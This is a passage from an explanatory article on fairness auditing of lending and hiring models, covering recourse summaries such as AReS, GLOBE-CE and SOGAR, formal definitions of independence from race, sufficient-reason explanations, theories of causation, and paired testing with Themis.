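| | Most accurate alternative | 99.40% (3.42) | 50.32% (2.48) | 92.23% (2.90) |
| Random forest | AReS | 72.43% (2.52) | **39.87% (1.09)** | 97.11% (1.78) |
| | Most accurate alternative | 65.88% (6.34) | 31.32% (1.35) | 92.37% (9.31) |
| Logistic regression | AReS | 99.53% (4.02) | 99.61% (1.28) | 100% (6.45) |
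| | Most accurate alternative | 100% (5.41) | 100% (1.69) | 100% (8.07) |

In every case, AReS was either the most accurate method or within half a percentage point of the most accurate, even though it gives the same advice to whole groups. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10 to 15 rules, so the summaries could be kept short with little loss of accuracy.

But for the random forest on German Credit, the summary's advice did not work for six out of ten rejected applicants. The summary still did better than the alternatives, but a lender could hardly rely on it as a description of the model. The average cost of 1.09 includes only people for whom the advice worked, so it is less reassuring than it looks. In the published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer also questioned the costs for logistic regression. AR should already find the lowest-cost recourse for a linear model, so if AReS appeared to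 find a lower-cost one, the likely reason was the settings used for AR.

### Could people spot a biased model?

Rawal and Lakkaraju also ran an online study with 21 participants. They wrote a bail model that required people who were not Caucasian to change twice as many features. For example, a Caucasian defendant who was unmarried and had neither property nor a job needed to get a job, while a defendant of any other race in the same position needed both a job and property. Participants saw either an AReS summary by race or averages of AR-LIME's individual recommendations. They were asked whether the model was biased against a racial group and, if so, how.

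In a follow-up, 36 more people did the same for a neural network and a logistic regression model. Rawal and Lakkaraju had made both models racially biased by trial and error.

| Biased model | Detected bias: AReS | Detected bias: AR-LIME | Described it correctly: AReS | Described it correctly: AR-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural network | 88.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
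| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

The first result is the most striking but the least convincing, because the hand-written model was itself a two-level recourse set, which AReS reproduced exactly. One reviewer questioned whether the comparison was fair, since the bias so closely matched the kind of rules AReS produces. The neural network was a better test, and AReS still had a clear advantage. With logistic regression, AReS was no better at detecting bias. It was still better at describing the bias, but the percentages suggest about nine people per group, which would make the difference only two people.

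Every model in these studies was biased, so the results do not show how often people would see bias in a fair model. A reviewer called the discussion of bias detection "a bit tenuous" and asked whether AReS tends to raise false alarms or also misses obvious cases. Other reviewers objected to the random feature costs and exaggerated claims. The conference accepted the paper, but the meta-reviewer asked Rawal and Lakkaraju to highlight the paper's limitations and tone down claims such as "first ever".

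### Unequal recourse is not the same as dependence on race

Recourse can be unequal even when the model doesn't use the protected attribute. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* describes a logistic regression model trained on German Credit without the applicants' gender. The cost of recourse still differed between men and women with similar predicted risk.

Recourse can differ between racial groups even when changing someone's race could never change the decision. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) gives a simple reason, which is that one group's incomes may be more spread out. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who earn over $50,000, and both groups' incomes follow a bell curve centred on that amount. The lender approves half of each group. But if the standard deviation is $5,000 in one group and $15,000 in the other, rejected applicants fall short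 by an average of about $4,000 in the first and $12,000 in the second, so a summary by race would show a large gap in recourse.

Recourse costs can also be equal when race affects every decision. Recall the lender that approves applicants when exactly one of "high income" and "white" is true. Every rejected applicant needs to change only their income, so the costs are equal. Someone who compared only the average costs would miss the problem, but someone who read the rules would notice that rejected white applicants would have to earn less and all other rejected applicants would have to earn more.

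AReS does not test the effect of race directly. According to Ley and colleagues, the same feature cannot appear both in the description of a subgroup and in the recommended change. So when race defines the subgroups, AReS never reruns the model with a person's race changed. It compares the options of different people, who may differ in many other ways.

The support threshold also prevents small racial groups from having their own rules. At a threshold of 1%, this affects any group that makes up less than 1% of the records, or fewer than about 94 people in the half of the bail data that Rawal and Lakkaraju used for recourse. The threshold may have to be much higher to make the method practical. Ley and colleagues found that a threshold of 22% on German Credit produced 119,708 candidate rules, which together could help 84% of rejected applicants. Raising the threshold to 32.3% made the list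 more manageable, but the remaining rules could help only 27%.

Rawal and Lakkaraju acknowledge that errors in a summary can hide real bias, especially against groups with few people in the data, or suggest bias that does not exist. They recommend running AReS several times with different settings and reporting the accuracy of each rule. They say AReS is meant to flag possible problems for further investigation "rather than to provide concrete evidence" that a model is unfair.

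### Faster and more accurate successors

AReS was slow. Ley and colleagues' reimplementation took 45 minutes on German Credit and over 18 hours on HELOC, a dataset of home-equity credit applications. They could reach the same accuracy in five minutes by filtering the candidate rules more aggressively.

*GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023), by the same researchers, gives a whole group one direction of change, such as higher income and less debt, but lets the size of the change vary from person to person. If δ is the direction and x is a person's current state, the new state is x + kδ, where k is the smallest number that gets that person approved. GLOBE-CE finds the direction by trying many random changes of the same size and keeping the one that gets the most people approved. For a neural network trained on HELOC, AReS covered 5.4% of rejected people after almost three hours, while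 GLOBE-CE covered 93% in under five seconds.

GLOBE-CE's user study also shows that a list of rules can easily mislead. The researchers built a model that required women to meet a stricter condition than men. But most rejected women already met that condition and needed only an easy change, while most rejected men did not meet theirs, so recourse was harder for men on average. Of the eight participants who saw AReS's rules, seven thought recourse was biased, but none described the bias correctly. Seven out of eight described it correctly with GLOBE-CE, which also showed how many people each rule applied to.

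That is a clear failure if the goal is to compare how much effort men and women must make. But AReS's rules did reveal the model's bias against women, so they were more useful for finding out whether sex affects decisions than this result suggests.

In *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning* (May 2026), Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues present SOGAR, a method that addresses AReS's lack of a meaningful guarantee. SOGAR sorts rejected people with a small decision tree and gives everyone who reaches the same endpoint the same advice, so nobody gets conflicting advice or none at all, as can happen with AReS. Users also don't have to choose weights in advance. SOGAR finds every tree whose advice can't be made easier to follow without failing more often, or made to fail less often without becoming harder to follow, and lets the user choose among them.

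On German Credit, SOGAR did better than AReS on every measure. Cost here means the largest change the advice requires in a person's percentile rank on any single feature, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | AReS: failures | AReS: cost | AReS: time | SOGAR: failures | SOGAR: cost | SOGAR: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 39% | 0.17 | 1,845 s | 0% | 0.02 | 28 s |
| XGBoost | 13% | 0.41 | 2,363 s | 2% | 0.09 | 26 s |
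| LightGBM | 65% | 0.19 | 680 s | 3% | 0.11 | 42 s |

XGBoost and LightGBM each combine many decision trees. On Adult, a larger dataset used to predict whether people earn over $50,000, AReS did not finish within an hour, while SOGAR took 13 to 21 minutes.

SOGAR's guarantee is much stronger than AReS's. Its trees are the best possible for the records, permitted changes and maximum tree size that the user supplies. The guarantee does not cover people outside those records, although SOGAR's results on held-out data were close to those on the data it used.

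Chatzis and colleagues also used SOGAR to audit a LightGBM model trained on Adult. The model gave an unfavourable prediction to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. SOGAR found 4,142 optimal trees, and women fared worse than men in 96.4% of them, measured by the sum of cost and failure rate. The gap was smallest among the trees that rarely failed but recommended high-cost changes. GLOBE-CE tends to produce recommendations like these, so an auditor who relied on it alone would probably have underestimated the disparity.

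Thousands of optimal summaries make it harder to attribute a gap to one arbitrary choice of settings, but the gap could still come from differences between the men and women in the data. Chatzis and colleagues warn that SOGAR might confuse such differences with bias, and might miss bias that depends on complicated relationships between features.

### Measuring whether recourse is fair

Researchers also disagree about what fair recourse means. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, proposed training models so that rejected people in different groups are, on average, equally far from approval. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* argues that distance is a poor measure of effort because it ignores how features affect one another. For example, a better job might also raise someone's income, so making both changes could take less effort than their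 separate distances suggest.

An average over rejected people also ignores how many people are rejected, as Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*. They propose multiplying each group's average cost by its rejection rate. In the running example, if all eight applications are equally common and each change costs 1, the average cost of recourse is 1 for rejected white applicants and 4/3 for other rejected applicants. The lender rejects half of the white applicants and three-quarters of the others. Averaged over everyone who applies, the cost is therefore 1/2 for white applicants and 1 for the others, which is twice as high rather than a third higher.

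Barrainkua and colleagues also measure social burden, which counts only the effort that recourse requires of qualified people whom the model wrongly rejects. A lender should not take credit for giving equally good advice to people it should have approved. Calculating social burden requires knowing who was qualified, but a lender seldom finds out whether someone it rejected would have repaid the loan.

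Making a model's decisions fairer does not necessarily make recourse fairer. In a November 2026 study, Cavus and Yardimci tried three ways of adjusting the training data, including reweighting, which gives more weight to records from under-represented combinations of group and outcome. For a linear model on HELOC, reweighting equalised the approval rates of qualified people with short and long credit histories, which had differed by a third. But across the datasets, the average extra distance that disadvantaged groups had to cover to get approved rose from 0.0076 to 0.0121.

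Cavus and Yardimci prefer a different adjustment, which duplicates or removes records close to the model's cut-off. On Adult, it raised women's rate of favourable predictions from about a third of men's rate to between 92% and 112% of it. However, among people who had high incomes, women became 61% to 77% more likely than men to get a favourable prediction, well outside the range they consider fair. The method also roughly halved one measure of the gap in recourse between groups, but the differences between adjustments on that measure were not statistically significant (p = 0.58).

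These measures also assume that a given change is equally difficult for everyone. Ley and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry costs in AReS do too. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) tests the effect of giving individuals different limits on what they can change. Using a partly synthetic loan dataset with equal numbers of people in every combination of race and gender, it finds that such limits can reveal disparities between these groups. The effect was strongest when the limits were correlated with race or gender. A summary that treats a $500 rise in monthly income as equally difficult for everyone would miss these disparities.

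Some newer methods make the recommendations themselves fair. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results. The program generates recourse that works equally often for different groups and gives them the same number of options. On the Adult dataset, with race as the protected attribute, one version succeeded for 99% of one group and 100% of the other. Ezzeddine and colleagues first trained the underlying models to treat groups more equally, partly to avoid "fairwashing", in which fair-looking explanations hide an unfair model.

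The example lender shows why that precaution matters. Every applicant it rejects, white or not, can win approval by improving their credit record, income or both. Recourse therefore succeeds for 100% of each group, even though race changes some of the lender's decisions.

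## What the claim "race is never a cause" asserts

Let a be the race recorded in an application and x everything else in it. A model f turns the two into a decision, f(x, a). Race is never a cause of the model's decisions if

f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x in the input domain and all races a and a′.

The claim "race is never a cause" means that no two possible applications that differ only in race get different decisions. This property is independence from race, which some papers call individual fairness, causal fairness or dependency fairness. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, call it noninterference, a term from computer security. Their definition concerns only the race entry that a program receives. They treat a person's actual race as a separate variable that nobody can set, since a person of another race would probably also have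 had a different spouse, address and job.

A model can mention race and still meet the condition. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, call a formula independent of a variable if some equivalent formula does not contain the variable. Likewise, a model is independent of race if a program that never receives race could make the same decision as the model on every input in the domain.

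If there are more than two racial categories, it is enough to compare each with one reference category, because any two that match the reference also match each other.

Whether the claim is true can depend on the input domain. The example lender's model approves applicants who have a good record and either have a high income or are white. Suppose the lender adds an earlier check that removes everyone with a low income. All the applicants who reach the model now have a high income, so it approves exactly those with a good record, and its decisions are independent of race over that domain. If the lender later drops the check, the claim becomes false, although the model has not changed.

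When a system involves chance, Datta and colleagues compare probabilities instead of decisions. In their definition, a system has ε-noninterference if, for every x, no outcome is more than e<sup>ε</sup> times as likely for one race as for another. Setting ε to 0 requires equal probabilities. With ε at 0.1, a lender could give an applicant of one race a 50% chance of approval and an otherwise identical applicant of another race a 54% chance.

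### Three weaker claims

Several weaker claims are easy to confuse with independence from race.

| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Race did not decide this case | Changing this applicant's race would not change the decision |
| Race has decided no case so far | The same holds for every application in the lender's records |
| Race has no average effect | Setting everyone's race to a or to a′ gives the same approval rate in a particular population |
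| Race is never a cause | Changing race would not change the decision on any input in the domain |

The last claim implies the other three, provided the applications concerned are in the domain. Datta and colleagues prove this for average effects. If a model has noninterference, race has no average effect in any population.

The reverse is not true for a single population. The lender's partial dependence plot was flat, although race decided every case. But if a model treats some x differently depending on race, then race has an average effect in a population made up entirely of people with that x. A model is therefore independent of race exactly when race has no average effect in any population that could be drawn from the domain. This is a good reason to want independence before deployment, when nobody knows who will apply.

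A model can be independent of race and still approve racial groups at different rates. The lender that looks only at income approves white applicants twice as often if 80% of them have high incomes and only 40% of other applicants do. Datta and colleagues show that equal approval rates and the absence of an average effect coincide when race is statistically independent of the model's other inputs, a condition that incomes and addresses rarely meet.

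### Biased decisions and biased classifiers

Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features could change it, and a classifier biased if it would make a biased decision on at least one possible input. If race is the only protected feature, a classifier is unbiased exactly when it is independent of race.

Their main tool is the sufficient reason, a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be removed without losing the guarantee. Sufficient reasons can be short. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes a neural network that distinguished the digits 0 and 1 in 256-pixel images with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a 0, a sufficient reason contained just three pixels. As long as those three stayed white, the network would classify the image as a 0, even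 if the other 253 pixels looked nothing like a 0.

The table lists every sufficient reason for each of the example lender's decisions.

| Record | Income | Race | Decision | Sufficient reasons | Biased decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | High | White | Approve | Good record and high income; **good record and white** | No |
| Good | High | Not white | Approve | Good record and high income | No |
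| Good | Low | White | Approve | **Good record and white** | Yes |
| Good | Low | Not white | Reject | **Low income and not white** | Yes |
| Poor | High | White | Reject | Poor record | No |
| Poor | High | Not white | Reject | Poor record | No |
| Poor | Low | White | Reject | Poor record | No |
| Poor | Low | Not white | Reject | Poor record; **low income and not white** | No |

Darwiche and Hirth prove two theorems about such lists. The first is that a decision is biased if and only if each of its sufficient reasons contains a protected feature. If one of the reasons contains no protected feature, changing the protected features leaves that reason intact, so the decision stays the same and is unbiased. Conversely, if the decision is unbiased, the applicant's unprotected features are enough to guarantee it. Removing unnecessary values from them one by one eventually leaves a sufficient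 reason with no protected feature.

The reasons need not all contain the same protected feature. In the paper's college example, sex and a rich hometown are both protected. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich hometown. One sufficient reason for admitting him is his grades and his sex, and the other is his grades and his hometown. Changing either protected feature alone would not change the decision, but changing both would get him rejected, so the decision is biased.

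The second theorem is about the whole model. A classifier is biased if and only if at least one of its possible decisions has a sufficient reason that contains a protected feature. One direction follows from the first theorem, because a biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, and every sufficient reason for that decision contains a protected feature.

For the other direction, take a sufficient reason that includes race.

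1. No value in a sufficient reason is superfluous, so without race the remaining values no longer guarantee the decision. Some input must therefore have all those remaining values and get the opposite decision.
2. That input must have a different race. Otherwise it would match the full reason and get the original decision.
3. Changing its race to the one in the reason completes the reason, so the decision changes back.

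The inputs before and after the last step differ only in race and get different decisions, so the proof also shows how to find a pair that demonstrates the bias. An auditor who learns that "good record and white" is a sufficient reason for approval should look for a rejected applicant with a good record. The lender rejects applicants with good records only if they have low incomes and are not white, and would approve them if they were white.

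### What a single explanation can prove

The lender would have approved the applicant in the first row of the table whatever their race, so race did not decide the case. But one of the two sufficient reasons for the approval is that the applicant has a good record and is white. By the second theorem, this one local explanation is enough to show that the classifier is biased.

Darwiche and Hirth also describe a form of explanation that makes this easy to see. For example, the lender would approve this applicant *even if* their income were low, *because* they have a good record and are white. They also define the complete reason for a decision as the combination of all its sufficient reasons. Here the complete reason is "a good record, and either a high income or being white", which happens to be the lender's entire rule for approvals.

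The applicant in the second row is identical except that they are not white. The only sufficient reason for their approval is a good record and a high income. This explanation is as complete and accurate as the first, but it does not show that the model depends on race. If race appears in a complete local explanation, the model depends on race, but its absence proves only that race did not decide that case.

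Race appears in the sufficient reasons for four of the eight possible applications, though it is a but-for cause for only two. Complete lists of sufficient reasons would therefore expose this lender more often than changing each applicant's race would. This advantage depends on having all the reasons, and a decision can have a great many. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, describe a model that approves anyone for whom at least half of n yes-or-no features are "yes". If there are 20 features, an applicant with "yes" for all of them has 184,756 sufficient reasons, because any ten of the features are enough. If being white is one of the 20, half of those reasons don't include it.

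A common way to find one sufficient reason is to start with all the applicant's features and remove each in turn if the rest still guarantee the decision. The result depends on the order in which the features are tested. For the white applicant with a good record and a high income, testing race first leaves "good record and high income", while testing income first leaves "good record and white". A lender that preferred not to mention race could test race first, and its explanation would still be correct.

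Methods that work from a shortened version of the model's rules can also miss reasons. The policy described earlier approves existing customers if they have a high income and new customers if they are white. Those two rules describe it completely, but a white existing customer with a high income has two sufficient reasons for approval. The first is being an existing customer with a high income, and the second is being white with a high income, which guarantees approval whether the customer is existing or new. Darwiche and Hirth use a formula of the same form to show that a method based on such a minimal set of rules can overlook the second reason, which here is the only one that mentions race.

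### Necessary to some decision or redundant in all of them

Bassan and colleagues extend the idea of a sufficient reason from one decision to the whole model. A global sufficient reason is a set of features such that any two inputs with the same values for those features get the same decision, whatever those values are. The set of all features always qualifies, so the interesting sets are those that leave some features out.

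The paper's central result is that every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. The key step is to show that if two sets S₁ and S₂ are both global sufficient reasons, so are the features they have in common. In slightly simplified form, suppose x and y are any two inputs that agree on the common features. We can build a third input with x's values for S₁ and y's values for S₂, because x and y agree wherever the sets overlap. This input must get the same decision as x, since it matches x on S₁, and the same decision as y, since it matches y on S₂, so x and y get the same decision. There can't be two different minimal sets, because their overlap would be a smaller global sufficient reason.

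It follows that every feature in the minimal global set is necessary to at least one decision, and every other feature is globally redundant. Bassan and colleagues call a feature necessary to a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason for that decision. They prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone could change the decision, so a necessary feature is a but-for cause. A feature is globally redundant if it appears in no minimal sufficient reason for the decision on any input.

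So if race influences the model at all, however diffusely, it is a but-for cause of some possible decision. For the example lender, the minimal global set contains record, income and race, because each is necessary for some possible decision. If race were outside the set, the model would not depend on it.

Removing features one at a time also finds the global set, and the order of removal does not affect the result. To settle the question about race, it is enough to check whether all the other features together determine every decision. This is the formal claim again, and checking it can take a great deal of computation for a large neural network.

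The two-group result relies on being able to combine values freely, as the construction of the third input does. If all white applicants live in one neighbourhood and all other applicants live in another, a model that approves only white applicants has two minimal global sets instead of one, because race and neighbourhood each determine every decision on their own. The formal claim is also true in this domain, because no two inputs differ only in race and so there is nothing to compare. An input domain for a claim about race therefore needs to include combinations that no real applicant has.

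Bassan and colleagues also define a graded measure, the share of cases in which the decision stays the same when some features are fixed and the others are redrawn at random. Redrawing only race leaves the example lender's decision unchanged 87.5% of the time, and race would be redundant only if that share were 100%.

### When income and race would each have been enough

The white applicant with a good record and a high income would still have been approved if only their race had been different or only their income had been lower, but not if both had changed. By the but-for test, neither their race nor their income caused the approval. This is called overdetermination. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, illustrates it with a forest where lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have started the fire. Applied literally, the but-for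 test implies that neither caused the fire.

Darwiche and Marquis discuss a formula, (x ∨ y) ∧ z, that has the same form as the lender's rule. When all three variables are true, changing x alone or y alone leaves the formula true, but changing both makes it false. Testing one feature at a time on this applicant would therefore miss the effect of changing x and y together.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that allows for this. Both the original 2001 version and the 2005 update apply the but-for test while supposing particular values for the other variables. If the applicant's income had been low, changing their race would have changed the decision. The definitions also require that the applicant would still have been approved with a low income if they remained white, which is true here. Being white therefore counts as a cause of the approval,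 and by the same reasoning so does having a high income.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows suppositions to hold other variables only at their actual values. If income stays high, changing race has no effect, so race alone is not a cause. Changing both income and race would reverse the approval, but changing just one would not, so the two together are the cause and race is part of it. Halpern regards this as close to ordinary usage, since what people call a cause is often only part of a cause under this definition. Anything that is part of a cause under the 2015 definition is also a cause under the two older definitions.

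Legal scholars use a similar idea called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) explains it, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. The paper's main objection is that the test does not define "sufficient". For a model's decisions, the obvious definition is that a set of feature values is sufficient if it guarantees the decision whatever the other features are. With that definition, race is a NESS cause of a decision exactly when it appears in one of the sufficient reasons, as it does for this applicant.

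The NESS test also covers lenders that apply different standards to different groups. Suppose a lender requires a high income from white applicants and a long residence from everyone else. A white applicant with both would be approved whatever their race. But being white and having a high income were together sufficient for approval, while a high income alone was not. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) considers a case with the same structure and concludes that the factor corresponding to being white is a cause. On this view, it is irrelevant that the factor's absence would also have been sufficient in combination with something else. Many people would agree that race played a part in the lender's decision, because it determined which standard the applicant had to meet.

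These definitions remain controversial. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes a case in which one person's action contributed to a death but was not a cause of it under either the NESS test or Halpern's latest definition. The paper suggests thinking of causes as factors that contribute causally to an outcome.

Whether race is a cause can also depend on how a program carries out a rule. In a standard example that Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, so her throw is the cause, even though Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, the lender's software could be written in two ways. For applicants with good records, one version checks race first and ignores income if the applicant is white, while the other checks income first and ignores race if the income is high. Both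 versions make the same decision on every application. But if the causal model includes the result of each check, race is the cause of our applicant's approval in the first version, and income is the cause in the second. Halpern observed in 2008 that disagreements about causes are often disagreements about the causal model.

### Why the simple test is enough for the whole domain

The but-for test is still adequate for finding out whether race is *ever* a cause, as long as the causal model contains only the inputs and the decision. Suppose race is part of a joint cause, so that changing race and some other features together would reverse a decision, but changing only some of them would not. If we change the other features first, the decision stays the same. If we then change race, the decision reverses. Race is therefore a but-for cause of the decision for the input in which only the other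 features have been changed.

For the white applicant with a good record and a high income, that input is a white applicant with a good record and a low income. The older definitions by Halpern and Pearl lead to the same input, since applying them involves setting income to low and then changing race. The NESS test does too, by Darwiche and Hirth's second theorem. The definitions differ on which decisions race caused, but if race is not a but-for cause anywhere in the domain, they all give the result that race caused none of them.

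The same reasoning covers several protected attributes. If changing race alone never affects a decision in the domain, and changing sex alone never does, then changing both never does, because the changes can be made one at a time. Bob's case shows that this inference fails for a single applicant. Changing his sex or his hometown alone made no difference to his decision, but changing both did. Each attribute does make a difference on its own for some other possible applicant.

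This agreement no longer holds if the causal model also includes the program's internal steps. The earlier program approves people with a good record who are "white or not white". If each half of that condition is treated as a separate step, being white is a cause of a white applicant's approval under Halpern's 2015 definition. Changing the applicant's race while holding the "not white" step at its actual result, false, would lead to a rejection. But the program could never produce that combination of results, and its decisions don't depend on race. The formal claim compares only inputs and decisions, so it avoids this problem.

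The but-for test can miss a model's dependence on race when it is applied only to actual applicants. If everyone who had applied to the example lender had a high income, changing an applicant's race would never change the decision, but "good record and white" would still be a sufficient reason for approving every approved white applicant. Sufficient reasons reveal the dependence because working them out means considering low incomes that do not occur in the files. An auditor would find the same dependence by running the model on applications with low incomes and changing the race in those.

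### Causes of one decision and causes in general

Philosophers distinguish type causation, which concerns general statements, from actual causation, which concerns particular events. Halpern's examples are "smoking causes lung cancer" and the claim that David's 30 years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year. The general claim can be true even if many smokers never get cancer, and even if something other than smoking caused David's.

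Datta and colleagues apply this distinction to disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race. Experiments on a decision system can establish type causation by showing that the system responds to race. But a person who sues over a decision usually has to show actual causation, meaning that race led to that particular decision, and this can be much harder to prove.

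Datta and colleagues explain that under US employment law, an employer can concede that race was a motive and still avoid paying damages if it shows that it would have turned the applicant down anyway for a lawful reason, such as a missing qualification. The last row of the table has the same structure. The lender rejects an applicant who is not white and has a poor record and a low income. The applicant's race and low income were together sufficient for the rejection, but so was the poor record alone. The lender could truthfully say that it would also have rejected a white applicant with the same record.

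"Race is never a cause" is a general claim, but it is stricter than most denials of type causation. Someone who denies that a drug causes headaches may mean only that it does not make them more common. A model could be free of race effects in that sense even if race decided many individual cases in opposite directions. The formal claim is that race is not a but-for cause of any decision the model could make. Winning lawsuits would not establish this. If everyone who sued the example lender had a poor record, the lender could defeat every claim that race was a but-for cause, even though its model depended on race.

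## Testing by changing race and nothing else

A paired test runs a model on two inputs that are identical except for race and compares the outputs. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, any difference between the two outputs must come from the change of race.

The tester doesn't need to know how race affects people's incomes or addresses. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain why. They distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. When a tester enters a different race, the entered value no longer depends on the person's true race, so the tester needs to know only that the inputs cause the output. For the same reason, Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should ignore correlations between known and unknown features. This is the version of SHAP that gave race no credit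 for the decisions of the lender that looked only at income.

The tester also does not need to know which decision was right. Software tests usually require an independent source of correct answers, called an oracle. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a paired test needs no oracle, because the tester only compares the program's two outputs. A computer can therefore generate and evaluate the tests automatically.

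Many social scientists object that changing race alone ignores its effect on everything else about a person. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, give the example of a bank that rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000. They use an assumed causal model to estimate that she would have earned 50,796 as a man, then compare her with men who earn about that much rather than with men on her actual salary. This answers a different question from the paired test, and the answer depends on the causal model. The paired test shows only what the bank's program does with her application, not why her salary is 35,000.

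Changing only a person's race can give very different results from also changing the traits that race affects. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a hiring program that uses only years of experience and the rank of an applicant's college. In the paper's simulated population, ethnicity affects college rank. When the researchers changed the ethnicity of 30,000 simulated applicants and adjusted their college ranks to match, 2,250 hiring decisions changed. Changing ethnicity alone would have changed none, because ethnicity is not an input to the program.

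### Themis

Themis, which Galhotra and colleagues released in 2017, was an early tool for running paired tests automatically. To estimate a program's causal discrimination score for race, the share of possible inputs for which race changes the output, Themis

1. generates a random application that fits a description of valid inputs, and runs the program on it;
2. runs the program again with each other race in turn, stopping if the output changes;
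3. updates p, the proportion of applications for which the output has changed; and
4. repeats these steps until the margin of error is small enough for the user.

After r applications, Themis calculates the margin of error as

z √(p(1 − p)/r),

where z depends on the desired level of confidence and is about 2.58 for 99%.

Themis would need about 500 random applications to estimate the example lender's score of 25% to within five percentage points with 99% confidence. That would be wasteful for a model with eight possible inputs, but the sample size would be the same for a model with trillions of possible inputs.

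Themis also calculates a group discrimination score, the difference between the highest and lowest group approval rates. The example lender approves 2 of the 4 possible white applicants and 1 of the 4 others, so its group score is 50% − 25% = 25%, the same as its causal score. The scores match because race never counts against a white applicant. With two racial groups, the causal score is the share of pairs in which the white applicant does better plus the share in which the white applicant does worse, and the group score is the difference between those shares. The lender that approves applicants when exactly one of "high income" and "white" is true therefore has a group score of 0% and a causal score of 100%.

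Users may also want to know which combinations of characteristics affect a program's decisions. Adding a characteristic never lowers the score, because if changing race alone can change an output, so can changing race, sex or both. Once the score for race alone exceeds the user's threshold, Themis can skip every larger set that includes race. This pruning reduced the number of tests for causal scores by an average factor of 148, or 26 by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme cases. But it works best on programs that discriminate heavily, so it helps least when a model may be independent of race.

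Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight systems. Each version was trained either on census data to predict whether people earned over $50,000 or on the German Credit dataset to predict credit risk. Twelve versions came from research on avoiding discrimination by race or gender. The table shows the estimated scores for four versions trained on census data.

| System | Designed to avoid discrimination by | Race: group | Race: causal | Gender: group | Gender: causal |
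|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified decision tree | Gender | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Modified naive Bayes | Race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Modified logistic regression | Race | 2.10% | 1.13% | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | Neither | 0.02% | 2.80% | <0.01% | <0.01% |

The decision tree treated men and women almost equally on average, yet changing gender altered its output for more than one input in ten. It also depended heavily on race. All 12 versions trained on census data had a causal score for race above zero, including the four designed to avoid racial discrimination. Those four scored between 0.08% and 1.78%. They were designed to produce similar rates of favourable outcomes across groups, which does not require a model to treat otherwise identical people alike.

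These scores are estimates. Galhotra and colleagues prove that a group score cannot exceed the corresponding causal score, but for race, the modified logistic regression's estimated group score is higher than its estimated causal score, presumably because of sampling error. They also write that Themis verified that many of the systems did not discriminate by race or gender, but a score from a random sample cannot verify that, however low it is.

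### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose a tester has run many paired tests and race has never changed the output. For any untested pair of applications, another model could match this one on every tested input but approve one application in that pair and reject the other. The tester would see identical results from both models, even though the second depends on race. Without other information about the model, the tester can rule this out only by testing every pair.

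What random tests can do is limit how common such cases are. If race changes the decision for a share p of inputs, the probability that n independent random tests all miss it is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on p:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a change, the bound is about 0.03%. If the tests used a random sample of the lender's applicants, race could still decide the outcome for about 300 of every million applicants. A million tests without a change would lower that to about three, but no number of random tests would lower it to zero.

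Themis's formula does not reflect this remaining uncertainty. If no output has changed, the estimated score p is 0 and so is the margin of error, whatever the number of tests. Themis therefore stops as soon as it has run its minimum number of tests. If that minimum were 1,000, the true score could still be as high as 0.3%. The formula relies on an approximation that is unreliable when an event has not yet occurred, so a tester who sees no changes should use the exact bound above.

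Random tests are especially likely to miss an effect of race that appears only under a rare combination of other features. Suppose a model uses race and 20 other yes-or-no features, and race matters under only one of the 1,048,576 combinations of the other 20. A tester would need about 3.1 million random tests for a 95% chance of finding that combination. Testing every combination would take about a third as many tests and would be certain to find it.

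This kind of exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical for larger models. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) evaluates testing tools on datasets that allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10<sup>15</sup> different inputs. At a million inputs per second, a computer could test every input in about nine seconds for the smallest dataset, but would take about 130 years for the largest.

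### Searching for a counterexample

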